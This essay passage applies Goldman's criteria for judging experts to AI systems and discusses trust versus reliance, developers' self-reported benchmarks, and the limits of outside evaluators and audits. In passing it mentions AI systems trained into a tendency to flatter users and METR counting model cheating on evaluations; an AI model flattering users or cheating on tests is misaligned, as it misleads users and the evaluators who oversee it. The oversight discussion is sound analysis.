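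Reliability does not end the regress either. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of racial segregation that starts from a random arrangement of people. If its random number generator is faulty, no one should trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. The original theory avoids the problem because it requires only that a process be reliable, not that people know it is. Durán and Formanek think a researcher who relies on a testing method should also be able to give reasons for thinking that it works. They admit in a footnote that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

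### Evidence available to a layperson

Most users can't carry out Durán and Formanek's tests, so they need evidence that a layperson can assess. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He objects to Hardwig's view that a layperson's trust is necessarily blind, and lists five kinds of evidence that could justify preferring one expert: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. People face a similar choice when two AI systems disagree, or when a chatbot contradicts their doctor.

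When laypeople can't judge an argument directly, Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. From a chatbot, such replies are nearly worthless as evidence, because it can answer any objection fluently within seconds whether it is right or wrong. Users can still judge a chatbot's argument directly when they can check its steps, as in a short calculation.

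**Agreement.** Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if he is usually right. If adviser X makes a claim, agreement from adviser Y counts as further evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X is right) > P(Y agrees | X is wrong)

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and X, who is right 80% of the time, says it is true. The odds that it is true are then 4 to 1. If Y is equally accurate and makes independent errors, Y's agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If Y copies X, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If Y agrees 95% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, the odds rise to about 6.3 to 1, or 86%.

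Agreement between AI models is some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. The same applies to agreement between people who use AI. If five doctors have all asked the same chatbot and accepted its answer, a patient has little more than one opinion. This is a practical reason to agree with Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, that experts should aim to judge the evidence for themselves, even if laypeople should often defer.

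A law degree is evidence of more than the ability to pass law exams, because people who pass them have usually learned related skills too. An AI system's score on an exam or other benchmark is much weaker evidence of how well it does other work. Goldman thinks that if some experts have proved themselves, a layperson can reasonably expect the people they train to be competent. Users can't assume that the next version of a good model will also be good.

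**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of reports paid for by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those paid for by non-profits. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, a favourable report is weaker evidence when it comes from a source that rarely publishes unfavourable ones. The developer of an AI system has income and a reputation to protect, even though the system itself does not. Training can also give the system something like a bias of its own, such as a tendency to flatter users.

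Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence for deciding whether to trust them. He argues that some claims become easy to check later, so judging the record doesn't always require the expertise it seems to require. In 2000, few people could have said whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Likewise, someone who can't repair a boiler can see whether an AI's suggested repair worked.

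A track record is often easier to get for an AI system than for a human expert. Goldman notes that a juror can't investigate the records of rival witnesses, but a lawyer can spend an afternoon testing an AI tool on 100 old questions with known answers. The record is a guide to future answers only if the system and the type of question stay much the same. It is also unavailable where mistakes never become obvious. For example, someone who follows an AI's advice on preventing heart disease may never find out whether it was good.

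Of the ways people judge human experts, checking their track record therefore carries over best to AI, while fluent argument loses nearly all its value as evidence. Interests that could bias an answer still matter, but a user has to look mainly at those of the company behind the system.

### Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for how users depend on AI outputs. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, which can be disappointed but not betrayed. A lawyer can reasonably resent a colleague who knowingly supplies a false citation, but not a stopped clock that makes the lawyer late for court.

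Later authors have applied this distinction to AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares AI with three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to have emotions, and the normative account requires that others can hold it responsible, so AI fails both. AI satisfies the rational account, but the paper argues that this account describes only a form of reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy. *Keep Trusting* quotes a stronger version of the objection from Thomas Metzinger, who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" although he was a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines on it.

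Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that even if these philosophers are right, psychologists still need to study what people do. In one preprint they cite, participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI", but not "I trust the moon". People also seem to expect more from AI than accuracy. Everett and colleagues separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which includes the belief that the system is sincere and follows ethical principles. In another preprint, on 20 AI systems, overall trust was more closely related to performance for some systems, such as Google Maps, and to morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

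This supports the philosophers' worry in one respect. A user who thinks a chatbot is sincere may take its answer as a promise that somebody has checked the facts. But people can have this false belief whether or not they use the word "trust", and correcting it matters more than banning the word. People can trust an AI system in Lee and See's sense, and may still be trusting people in Baier's sense when they use one. If a developer hides a bad test result, users have grounds to feel betrayed and not just disappointed.

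Ryan raises a concern about responsibility that is harder to dismiss, arguing that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who develop and use it. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less responsible for decisions in a simulated drone strike when an AI assisted them. They also report critics' concern that companies can use the label "trustworthy AI", and could use certificates, to appear responsible without committing to anything.

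### Measurements that developers make themselves

Users who rely on a published score often have to trust the company that built the system. Developers report many benchmark results for their own models, and they usually choose which tests to run, which settings to use, and which results to announce. These choices can mislead users even when every reported score is accurate. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave the higher of the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

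In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. According to the post, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the company was relying on its product to measure that product's share of the work.

This is a reason for caution, but the figure is still useful. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with leading 5% of the work that people led, February's figure would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. It was under 1%, so such mistakes must have been rare in February. They could explain the rise to 26% only if they became much more common, for example because the rating model, its instructions or the type of work changed. An outside rater could test this by rating a random sample of work from both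 months without seeing Anthropic's ratings.

Developers also publish results that reflect badly on them, and these deserve more weight than favorable ones. For instance, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified cast doubt on a benchmark the company had created.

### What outside evaluators and auditors add

An outside evaluator who only repeats a developer's test, as the Center for AI Safety did, guards against false reporting but little else. Evaluators add more when they choose the tests and decide how to count the results, as METR did when it reported separate time horizons for different ways of counting cheating.

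Evaluators who work only with a finished model may still miss what happened inside the company, such as unpublished tests. Embedded evaluators, who come from an outside organisation but work inside the company, could in principle see more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had made the same pledge for OpenAI. Both commitments were voluntary. They give users a reason to expect better evidence later, but they are not evidence about any system.

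Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. AI companies replace their models so often that these audits will probably come too late for most of the systems people use now.

How much an audit can find depends on who chooses what the auditor sees. Suppose a company has 200 incident records, ten of which show serious failures. An auditor who picks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero, and the auditor might have no way of knowing. An embedded evaluator who must rely on the company's own logs and test software has a similar problem. In Goldman's terms, the evaluator's agreement with the company adds little evidence if the evaluator would have been just as likely to agree had the company been wrong.

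Auditors can also depend on the company in other ways. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire, and who has a financial interest in giving testimony that will bring more work. An auditor whom the company selects and pays has a similar incentive. The company may also control publication. For example, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

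Readers of an audit still face the regress of trust, because they now rely on the auditor. Hardwig would say they have extended their dependence on experts. But this can be worthwhile if the auditor has its own evidence and would lose business or reputation by missing a fault, because a false claim then has to get past two organisations with different interests.

An audit is also useful only for the question its auditors set out to answer. An auditor may confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without measuring how often its model invents a court case. Amodei's proposal was part of a plan for controlling the pace of advanced AI, and evaluators with that goal may never test legal citations. A law firm that wants to know the error rate on its own work will probably have to check a sample of citations itself.
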